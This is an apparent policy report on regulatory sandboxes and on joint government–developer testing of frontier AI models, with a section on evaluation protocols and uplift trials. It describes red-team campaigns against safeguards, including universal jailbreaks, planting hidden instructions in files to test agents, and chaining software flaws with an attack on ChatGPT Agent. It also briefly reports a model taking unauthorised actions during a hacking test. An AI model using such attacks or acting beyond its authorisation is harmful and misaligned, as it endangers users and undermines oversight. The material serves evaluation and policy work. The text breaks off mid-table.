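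Small trials can miss rare harms. If a lending app seriously harms one customer in 2,000, a trial with 500 customers has about a 78% chance of finding no such case. Among a million customers, the app would seriously harm about 500. The trial also wouldn't reveal harm that arises only when many lenders use the same app.

The FCA declined to answer Brown and Piroska's detailed questions, so they had to rely on its public statements and secondary sources. They therefore explain how riskwashing could happen but don't establish how often it does. The CFPB eventually had a similar worry about Upstart's letter.

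Knight and Mitchell argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandboxes disadvantage competitors left outside, because a firm inside gets lighter rules and quicker answers while its rivals bear the full regulatory burden. A durable standard would largely remove this objection, since the rivals could use it too.

Regulators can partly correct for skewed samples by deciding for themselves what to test. The OECD distinguishes sandboxes that firms request from those that regulators start to test their own rules. NASA's trials resembled the second type, as do the FCA's newer group tests. Capture is harder to address. Regulators know less than firms with or without a sandbox, and Paech and Cohen's *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* lists this gap among six challenges drawn from financial regulation. Avoiding firms would widen the gap. Outside researchers and consumer groups could help by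 checking what firms tell officials.

The OECD suggests commissioning an independent evaluator for some sandboxes, particularly large or complex ones. It also advises officials to collect baseline data before a test and to ask afterwards whether the results are robust enough to support or disprove the original hypothesis. It says a good test plan should let officials choose between outcomes such as approving a product, requiring changes and prohibiting it.

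These are sensible criteria, but the OECD's outline for an evaluation report has no entry for whether somebody else could repeat the test. Officials and firms normally write test plans in strict confidence, which makes repetition harder. The OECD says that sandboxes rarely lead straight to new regulation, that changes to guidance are more common, and that even South Korea, with its considerable experience of regulatory experiments, finds it difficult to turn results into better rules. It suggests counting updates to laws and standards as one measure of a sandbox's impact. This would be a better measure of lasting value than the amount of money participants raise.

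### The EU AI Act's sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join one with other states. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time. The Act still applies, but authorities cannot fine the company for breaching it if the company follows the plan and their guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

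States originally had until 2 August 2026 to open the sandboxes. An amendment that entered into force six days before that deadline extended it to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). When negotiators agreed the delay in May, only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). It was presumably Spain's, the only one running in August 2025 according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The European Parliament says the amendment also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, open an EU-wide sandbox.

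Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties under the Act. In December 2025 the Spanish authority published compliance guides it had developed from the pilot. Companies that took no part can use them, so the pilot has already produced more for outsiders than many of the financial sandboxes did. The guides are still only guidance, and a company that follows them can't assume that another country's authority will agree that it complies.

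At the end of a trial, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what everyone learned. Under the EU AI Act, the bodies that check products must take this report into account in the company's favour and speed up their assessment "to a reasonable extent", but the report does not replace that assessment. Under draft rules from December 2025, an exit report would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation on artificial intelligence*.

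Exit reports could inform standards, but the EU AI Act lets an authority publish one only if the company explicitly agrees. Even the Commission needs the company's agreement to see it. A company that has spent months working out how to test its recruitment software has little reason to give the method to competitors. The draft rules require public annual reports on each sandbox's activities, but these may leave out details that another tester would need.

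Different authorities may also measure different things. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that states face considerable challenges in building the capacity to run sandboxes, and that firms may shop around for the sandbox that suits them if states take different approaches. Two authorities could test similar recruitment software, one comparing its shortlisting rates for men and women and the other comparing its error rates. Their reports would be at least as hard to combine as two banks' results from Veritas.

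Article 58 of the EU AI Act has the Commission adopt common rules for sandbox plans and exit reports. The Commission could use these rules to require a separate section on test methods in each exit report and publish that section by default, leaving trade secrets in the rest. *Learning from Practice* (2025), by CIPL, a think tank with links to industry, also favours publishing exit reports and aligning evaluation criteria, so some companies might not resist.

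The EU can already give a good method legal effect through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. This works much like a means of compliance for drones. But the EU doesn't yet require anyone to pass sandbox methods to the committees that write these standards.

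### The SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, centres on waivers. A company that develops or uses AI would identify a federal regulation that hinders it and ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have it waived or modified. The company would have to describe the risks and explain how it would limit them. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total.

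By the end of a ten-year trial, a company may have so many customers and employees that officials hesitate to end its waiver. Allen describes this happening with Canada's crypto platforms. Regulators could either enforce the ordinary rules, which would in effect shut the platforms down, or keep extending the exceptions.

Under the bill, the White House office would report to Congress on the individual waivers, and Congress could then amend or repeal the rules for everyone. But this process is more likely to produce a looser rule than a test. Suppose 30 companies operate for several years without a required inspection and report no serious incidents. Congress might abolish the inspection for all companies, and it would still have no method for finding one whose product is unsafe.

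The company's description of the risks is the part of the bill most likely to lead to standards. An agency could ask each applicant to state what the existing rule protects, propose a way to measure that protection, and show that the product does at least as well. It could renew a waiver only if the company had submitted results from a method that other applicants could use. NIST could then turn the best of these methods into a draft standard. The bill would need amending to require any of this.

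### How frontier testing differs from a sandbox

In frontier testing, as in a sandbox, officials and a company examine a new product together, often before most people can use it. But only a handful of companies build frontier models. This makes it easier to agree on a method, because few people need to accept it and the volunteers make up most of the industry. It also makes it harder for the testers to stay independent. The FCA can turn away most applicants and still fill its sandbox, whereas an institute that offends one developer may lose access to a large share of the models it exists to test. Allen's worry about cheerleading is therefore more serious here. A method that a few large companies helped to write may also suit newcomers badly.

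Frontier models change within months, which mostly makes standards harder to set. If an evaluation took as long as the FCA's report on AI Live Testing, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results were published. A partial solution, suggested by the drone standards, is to standardise whatever changes slowly. Testers can agree on how to count attempts, state uncertainty and report which tools a model had, while replacing the tasks as models improve. New abilities will sometimes require new procedures too. For example, a protocol for models that answer questions won't be enough for models that work alone for days.

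Dangerous test content also makes it harder for outsiders to use a protocol. A bank can publish its fairness test, but a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen may contain information that would help them do it. Institutes can share such material with vetted laboratories, but then far fewer people can find mistakes in it. Secrecy does make the test less likely to end up in models' training data. The subject matter also gives developers a reason to take part, because government security agencies know things about weapons and cyberattacks that developers do not.

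Often there is also no rule to relax. Sarro points out that Canada's crypto platforms had a reason to enter the sandbox only because broad prohibitions already covered them. A developer that can lawfully release a model without any test joins for other reasons, such as expert advice, its reputation or the hope of avoiding stricter laws, and it can leave when those reasons weaken. There may also be no rule that gives the finished method legal effect. But without existing rules, an institute has no protections to weaken, and no developer depends on it for a waiver. Riskwashing is still possible, because a developer can advertise that a government tested its model without publishing the results.

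## How government institutes and developers test frontier models together

American and British officials test frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. In May 2026 the US centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced that the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements.

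The US and British institutes published their first joint results in late 2024, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Before release, they had tested both models on biology, hacking and software development. In one test of o1, the US institute gave the model 40 publicly available hacking exercises. It solved 18 (45%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%), so a few lucky runs could explain much of the gap. The institutes warned that they had limited time and resources.

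The institutes published their results four weeks after Anthropic released its model and about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. This was too late for outside readers to influence either launch, but the institutes wrote the reports themselves and included scores and comparisons.

### A joint test from start to finish

One of the best-documented joint tests is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers most of the steps, and documents from Anthropic and US CAISI help fill in the rest.

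The partners begin with an agreement. According to slides by NIST (2026), the US centre uses memorandums of understanding that give it privileged access to models before and after release, let it share results confidentially, and waive the company's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because companies normally ban people who try to break their safeguards. This reverses the arrangement in a financial sandbox, where the regulator may relax its rules for a firm.

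They then settle the scope. A capability test measures what a model can do when it does not refuse, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get forbidden help from the finished product. UK AISI was testing safeguards, and OpenAI's policies defined what counted as biological misuse. If those policies allowed a question, answering it would not count as a failure, however much the answer helped an attacker. Testers have to use some definition of misuse, but an outsider would need to see it before relying on the result.

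Joint tests also leave out many possible harms. The US centre concentrates on hacking, chemistry and biology, and on general skills such as programming and mathematics. The British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told Fortune (2025) at the time that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority.

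OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance on biological misuse and "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the public version's guardrails. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, as well as live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content.

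Model versions with reduced safeguards matter most for measuring capability. Suppose a model is given 100 hacking tasks, refuses 70, and solves 18 of the other 30, for a score of 18%. A version that never refuses might solve 60. The lower score describes what an ordinary user would get, but anyone who bypasses the refusals or steals the model would get something closer to the higher one.

With deep access, UK AISI could find weaknesses in safeguards faster, but its success rate would overstate an ordinary criminal's chances of getting past them. Unlike a real attacker, it knew how the defences worked and did not have to worry about being banned.

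The testers also have to design the attacks and decide what counts as success. UK AISI's team included specialists in both biosecurity and attacks on AI systems. They looked for universal jailbreaks, a demanding target because the same method has to get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests.

To test AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, the US centre built an imitation of Google's office programs and filled it with thousands of realistic files. Testers can hide malicious instructions there and see whether an agent follows them, without endangering anyone's real email. The centre also has a system that automatically searches for stronger attacks. NIST explains that security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they would be against an attacker who adapts. Separate research agreements let the centre use private benchmarks from outside organisations,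 so it does not have to write every test itself.

The British test ran in rounds in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The technical teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems in response to the testers' findings. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers during critical phases.

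Testing in rounds probably finds more flaws than a single test before launch, but it makes progress harder to measure. Suppose testers need 10 hours to break the first version and 40 hours to break the third. The safeguards may have improved, or the testers may have used up their best ideas. The testers may also have learned a lot about the system, in which case the 40 hours understate the improvement. Giving the first and last versions to two new teams of similar skill would allow a fairer comparison.

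UK AISI sent OpenAI its findings in more than a dozen detailed reports. In the United States, national security agencies also learn from the tests what a developer's model can do. The centre leads a taskforce with members from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy, homeland security and defence. Their experts help with evaluations, and one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

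The last step is publication. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed these accounts and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same two weeks later. The companies under test wrote the main public reports this time, whereas the institutes had written them in 2024.

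### What the testers found and what changed

The clearest example of a fix involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. The US centre found two new security flaws in it. In certain circumstances, these could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

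At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

This is good evidence that a joint test can make a product safer, since the account includes a specific flaw, a measured success rate and a rapid repair. It also shows why testers need enough time, because they would have recorded two harmless flaws if they had stopped after their first analysis. But the centre had used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked, and it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so customers were using the product before anyone found the problem.

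In response to UK AISI's reports, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some of its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. This last point is partly an inference, because OpenAI had switched off its bans for the test.

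Government testers also found several ways past Anthropic's classifiers, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but in one case it decided that a patch was not enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A redesign is stronger evidence of the testers' influence than a patch, because it takes more work and should also stop attacks that the testers did not try.

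The companies chose which findings to describe, and neither published a full list with the date of each repair. Some of the flaws might have been found anyway. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns, which is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The institutes also have an interest in reporting success, since it helps to justify their budgets. Still, companies have little reason to invent security flaws in their own products, so the individual findings are probably real, though it is less certain how much safer the products became overall.

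Other developers can check their own systems for the same general weaknesses, but they can't repeat the tests because the companies' accounts leave out the full set of tasks, the number of attempts and any pass mark. For outsiders, these joint tests have so far been more like the advice a firm gets in a regulatory sandbox than like NASA's trials of drone traffic software.

### The American centre and the British institute

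| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Leadership | An acting director, who also runs NIST | A permanent director, Henry de Zoete |
| Access to unreleased models | Agreements with five US developers | Voluntary access, interrupted in September 2026 |
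| Reports on leading models | Stopped in 2026 | Still publishes some findings |

The British budget in the table is approximate because it comes from the one-eighth ratio that ABC News reported. The American budget is very small for the work involved. If the centre received $10 million a year from August 2024 to May 2026, it could have spent an average of at most about $400,000 on each of its 40 evaluations, even if it spent nothing on writing guidance or studying foreign models.

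The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Chris Fall, who announced the new agreements in May 2026, resigned that July after three months as director (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

UK AISI has more money and, for now, more freedom to publish. Its December 2025 report on trends in AI capabilities drew on tests of more than 30 models. In 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's hacking tests. The disclosure was awkward for the institute as well as for Anthropic, and being able to report such results makes the institute's findings about developers easier to trust.

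The US centre has advantages that more funding could not easily provide. All five developers with agreements are subject to US law, and the centre can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. It also held the stronger position in an arrangement prone to disputes, as British officials discovered in September 2026.

### Who can stop a test

Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US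 officials had examined them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

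That explanation does not show why the previous model, Mythos 5, was treated differently. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, but UK AISI was still allowed to test it. Perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied, or the Americans had finished with Mythos 5 sooner. The unauthorised actions in the British test may also have made Anthropic more cautious, since it paused some external hacking evaluations afterwards. Publicly, the company said only that it was working with the US government to expand access.

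In October, the White House reversed its position and again allowed American developers to share unreleased models with UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change.

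The interruption lasted only weeks, but several important models came out during it. UK AISI can test a public model after release, as any customer can, but by then it is too late for the developer to strengthen its safeguards before launch. The institute also needs special permission to test a model such as Mythos 5.1, which was available only to certain American organisations.

Voluntary access depends on at least two decisions outside the institute's control, one by the company and one by the company's government. Even with its larger budget, UK AISI needed a minister to ask Washington to let it test models. A technically excellent British protocol could therefore still have gaps in its results for reasons unrelated to the test.

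### Who controls the results

The US centre can still get models, but it has stopped telling the public what it finds. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly directed it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The Associated Press asked the White House about the centre for its November story and received a general statement about American leadership in AI.

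Control over the centre's staff has also been moving toward the White House. The Associated Press described an informal arrangement in which officials report to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a news report of a more definite plan, under which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months before that, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

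Cairncross runs the office that asked companies to withhold models from Britain. The office has also refused to release key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI models, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. One White House office therefore influences who tests a model, which staff do the work and what the public may read about the rules, and nobody outside government can easily check whether it uses that influence well.

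Some of the centre's work is still public, including NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, and documents on statistics and on monitoring models after release. In March 2026 the centre was preparing guidelines on AI agent security. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, still lists guidelines and standards among the centre's tasks. The reported order to stop publishing concerned the capabilities of particular models, so work on methods can apparently continue.

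A method document explains how to run and report a test, and any laboratory can use it on any suitable model. A model report gives the results of one test on one model. If the centre publishes only methods, a buyer can learn how to examine a model but not what government testers found.

Laboratories also need published results to check their own work. NIST sells jars of peanut butter with certified nutrient values, which food laboratories use to check that their instruments are accurate. A government score on a widely available model could serve a similar purpose. If the centre reported 62% with a stated uncertainty and another laboratory got 35% using the same protocol, that laboratory would know to look for a mistake. Without the official result, it might publish 35% without discovering that one of its tools had failed.

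Critics fear that politics will soften the centre's findings, and Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a finding. But because the reports are no longer published, outsiders could not compare what the testers found with what the government later claimed.

The industry's influence is a separate worry that predates the move towards the White House. When OpenAI first offered the American institute early access to a model, Schwartz argued in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that the company's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the purpose of the tests. A developer can also influence testing without lobbying, because it decides how much access to give, its policies may define what counts as misuse, and it may publish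 the only detailed account of the results.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one major developer doesn't seem to want it to disappear. But a company can want a well-funded tester for good reasons, such as free help from security experts, and still prefer that the tester not speak publicly about its products.

Some supporters of closer ties to the White House think proximity to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official also said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Both arguments are plausible, because a small office inside a standards agency can find it hard to get the attention of intelligence chiefs, and a test result is of little use if the people who need it hear about it too late. But by November the promised benefits had not yet appeared.

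Confidentiality is easier to justify. Companies gave government testers unprotected models, unreleased safeguards and lists of known weaknesses, which would be foolish if everything might become public. Publishing an unfixed flaw would also help attackers. Even a score alone can be sensitive if criminals could use it to identify the model that is best at breaking into computers.

These are reasons to withhold details or delay a report, but not to publish nothing. The institutes published scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024, and both companies gave testers deep access the following year, so publication evidently did not deter them. The centre has also published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. It can test those models without DeepSeek's secrets, so the need to keep a developer's trust can't explain a halt that includes them.

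Partners could settle much of this before a test begins. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. A testing agreement could set a similar deadline for a short public report. The report would list the model's name and version, the kinds of test, and the scores and their uncertainty, and would state whether the developer had fixed the serious problems. Officials could remove dangerous details, but they would have to say so. Testers would then know the rules for publication before either the company or the White House had seen an unwelcome result.

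## The evaluation protocols written so far

The US centre has stopped reporting on leading models but still publishes methods. The broadest is NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks that it issued on 30 January 2026. NIST describes the practices in it as preliminary and voluntary. The guide is for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI systems.

### NIST AI 800-2

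Testers who follow AI 800-2 write down what the test should measure and how the result will be used before they choose a benchmark. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that they should also record whether the benchmark measures the capability directly or is only a proxy for it. For example, if a hospital wants a model that summarises discharge letters, medical exam questions are a proxy for that skill, while 200 real letters with checked summaries measure it directly.

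The centre says automated benchmarks work best when answers are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. It warns that they work less well for subjective or changing tasks, or when a person and a model work together. The hospital might therefore still need doctors to mark the summaries.

The tester then designs the protocol, runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs. The centre gives four principles for the design: results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use, costs should be controlled, and the model should get the prompts and settings it needs to perform well. These principles can conflict. A prompt that improves one model's results may worsen another's, so a tester has to choose between identical conditions and each model's best performance. The tester also has to decide whether to allow internet access, because a model that can search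 the web may find the answers there.

Testers should report results with a confidence interval or standard error that reflects both the randomness in the model's answers and the choice of tasks. The centre also suggests publishing the result for each task and, as an emerging practice, the transcripts of what the model did. Claims should stay within what the test measured. For example, a tester who finds that a model repaired 62% of 200 small Python programs can report that result, but should not claim that the model can replace a junior programmer.

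NIST does not say which parts of this advice came from testing models with their developers. The parts on bugs and leaked answers probably did, because testers tend to learn about such problems by encountering them.

NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed. The International Network's guide, published in July, still cites the draft. NIST has issued other documents, including AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of benchmark results. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft that sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments of any kind of AI system.

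### What commenters objected to

NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, so the known objections come from groups that released their own letters.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the centre concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. Suppose two models each score 70% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. A tester can't distinguish them from a single run. If the tester runs every task five times, the first solves 70 tasks on all five attempts, but the second does so on only about 17 (0.7⁵ × 100). A company could use the first safely by not giving it the 30 tasks it fails, but couldn't predict when the second would fail.

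The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen steadily. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. In the draft, the number of runs is mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Consistency matters in tests for buyers, who need to know how often a product will fail. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the chance of succeeding at least once matters more, because an attacker who can try again may need only one success. Both measures need repeated runs, so the case for requiring repeated runs is strong, though five runs cost about five times as much as one.

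The Princeton letter also warns about mistakes in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known marking errors from one customer service benchmark, almost all the scores for how well agents predicted their own failures improved.

Eighteen civil society groups made a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried the guidance on language models that recommend houses to buyers, to see whether they steered people by race. It concluded that testers make the most important decisions at the start, when they choose what to measure. Even a well-run test will miss discrimination if it doesn't compare results between racial groups. The groups want NIST to require such comparisons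 for models used in housing, lending, employment and similar fields, but NIST can only recommend them in voluntary guidance.

NFHA also had two practical problems that apply to almost any benchmark. Its automated scoring missed invented information and faulty prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw data. It also depended on another AI model to mark the answers, and a company can withdraw such a model at any time. A laboratory repeating the test would then need a replacement and would have to check that it marks in the same way.

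The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks for more guidance on using test results for certification and more guidance for readers without technical training. Insurers and regulators increasingly rely on such results, and most of them won't run the tests themselves.

### The International Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guide on AI 800-2 but wrote it for third-party testers, who often have little money and use tests that others have designed. The guide's main addition is advice on elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what the model can do.

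The Network deals with the conflict between comparing models fairly and getting the best performance from each by treating marking and prompting separately. Testers should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they can use different prompts and settings for each model to find out the most it can do.

However, searching for a good prompt can produce a misleading score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whichever prompt it gets. A tester who tries 20 prompts on those tasks and reports the best score will report about 73% on average, with the increase due entirely to chance.

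To avoid this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Testers explore with perhaps two to five tasks. They adjust prompts and settings on another 70% to 80%, and take the final score from the remaining 20% to 30%, which they should not look at beforehand.

This makes the score fairer but less precise. A tester who starts with 200 tasks might have only 50 left for the final score. A result of 60% would then have a 95% range of roughly 46% to 74%, compared with 53% to 67% with all 200 tasks. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few tasks should probably keep more of them for the final score.

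Much of the remaining advice is about records. Testers should note which settings they tried and rejected, their reasons, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should keep full logs along with the versions of the model and the code. If they use an AI model to mark answers, they should compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. Another laboratory that gets a different score can then look for the cause.

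One of the Network's checks looks too weak. Testers should compare their exploratory results with the developer's published scores, in case a hosting company is serving a faulty or cut-down version of the model. But the exploratory set may contain only five tasks. If the developer reports 60% and the hosted version's success rate has fallen to 40%, that version will still score 60% or higher on five tasks almost a third of the time. Testers need more tasks, and they should consider that a mismatch may come from an error in the developer's score.

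The guide leaves out much of what institutes and developers test together. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) or the particular difficulties of testing AI agents. For agents, it refers readers to sources including AI 800-2 and an example protocol by METR, a non-profit that tests them. An outsider could use the guide to measure what a model knows about computer security, but not to repeat the attack that exposed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

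Joint tests with developers influenced the guide only indirectly, through AI 800-2 and the institutes' own experience. For instance, the Network cites a joint paper by the British and American institutes on how to read test logs. Unlike AI 800-2, the guide is not a draft, but following it is voluntary.

### Measuring uplift

The Network also excludes studies of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the means they already had. The US centre has begun writing guidance on these studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first draft, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November. "SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", as in the centre's new name. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so it may still change, and it is too new to have a record of use.

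Other recent work shows which choices the writers of such guidance have to make. The usual design is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns participants either to use the model or to join a control group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an early classroom exercise in which people without scientific training got sensitive information from chatbots. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show whether they would have found the same information with a search engine. An early study of GPT-4 and biological weapons had a control group and found no statistically significant effect, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real one.

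The choice of control group can decide the result. Scale Labs and its partners compared novices who had AI models with novices limited to internet search, on biology tasks done at a computer. The novices with AI consistently did better, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that instead compared the new model with a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer found no gain and concluded that Beam added no material biological weapons risk.

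Both comparisons are reasonable. Comparing with search shows how much AI helps, while comparing with an open model shows how much this release adds. If every developer compared their models only with open models, each new model could look harmless while the help available to novices kept growing. The *Threshold Exceedance* paper defines material uplift relative to other publicly available research or tools, such as search, published literature and online forums. This definition does not settle which comparison to use, because a downloadable model is arguably a public tool too.

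Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. A written plan is easy to mark, but a person with a good plan may still fail in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines a 2025 trial in which novices did real laboratory work. One explanation for the lack of uplift was that novices didn't have the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. The transcripts suggested that the models' frequent incorrect advice was also a cause. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 result may no longer hold.

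Such trials go out of date quickly, and there is no agreed way to deal with this. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and found partial solutions, including shared libraries of tasks and testing software with numbered versions. These could help a laboratory start a new trial sooner, but it would still have to recruit people and wait for them to finish.

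*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules based on a framework from social science. Researchers should ask whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the outcome captures the skill in question, and whether the result applies outside the study. They should also report enough detail for others to check and repeat the work.

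### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer and a government institute want to test whether a model can help a novice with laboratory planning. They first have to define "help", "novice" and "planning", because each could mean several things. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* advises testers of dangerous capabilities to specify who the user is, what the user already has, and which bottleneck the model might remove. In this example, the bottleneck is choosing the steps, equipment and timetable for an experiment.

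The partners use only harmless experiments, such as measuring how temperature affects the speed at which baker's yeast ferments sugar. They can then share all the materials with other laboratories. They agree on the following protocol:

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Novice | An adult who has taken no science course since school |
| Task | Write a plan for one of six harmless experiments within three hours |
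| Groups | Web search only; search plus an older open model; search plus the new model |
| Number of people | 160 in each group, assigned by lottery |
| Model | One fixed version, with refusals switched off and the highest reasoning setting |
| Practice | Half an hour for everyone, on an experiment outside the six |
| Marking | Two laboratory scientists who do not know which group wrote the plan, with a third to settle disagreements |
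| Success | The plan contains no error on a list of critical points, such as a missing control |
| Main result | Share of successful plans with the new model, minus the share with search only |
| Action | If the difference is 15 percentage points or more, the developer screens biology conversations more strictly |

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results, so the partners have to block those answers to keep the search group, which is the control, from using AI. Elicitation applies to people as well as to the model, so everyone gets practice. A novice who doesn't know how to question a chatbot may get little from a very capable one.

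The partners first try out the instructions and the marking list on separate volunteers. They then finalize the whole protocol in writing before anyone in the study uses the new model. The Network lists this step, called preregistration, as good practice. It stops the partners from changing the definition of success after seeing which one gives a convenient answer.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect the partners want to detect. If 30% of novices succeed with search and 45% with the model, a trial with 160 people in each group has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 30 people in each group, the chance would be less than 25%, so a finding of "no significant uplift" would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

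Suppose the results are as follows:

| Group | Successful plans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 48 of 160 | 30% |
| Search plus the older open model | 68 of 160 | 42.5% |
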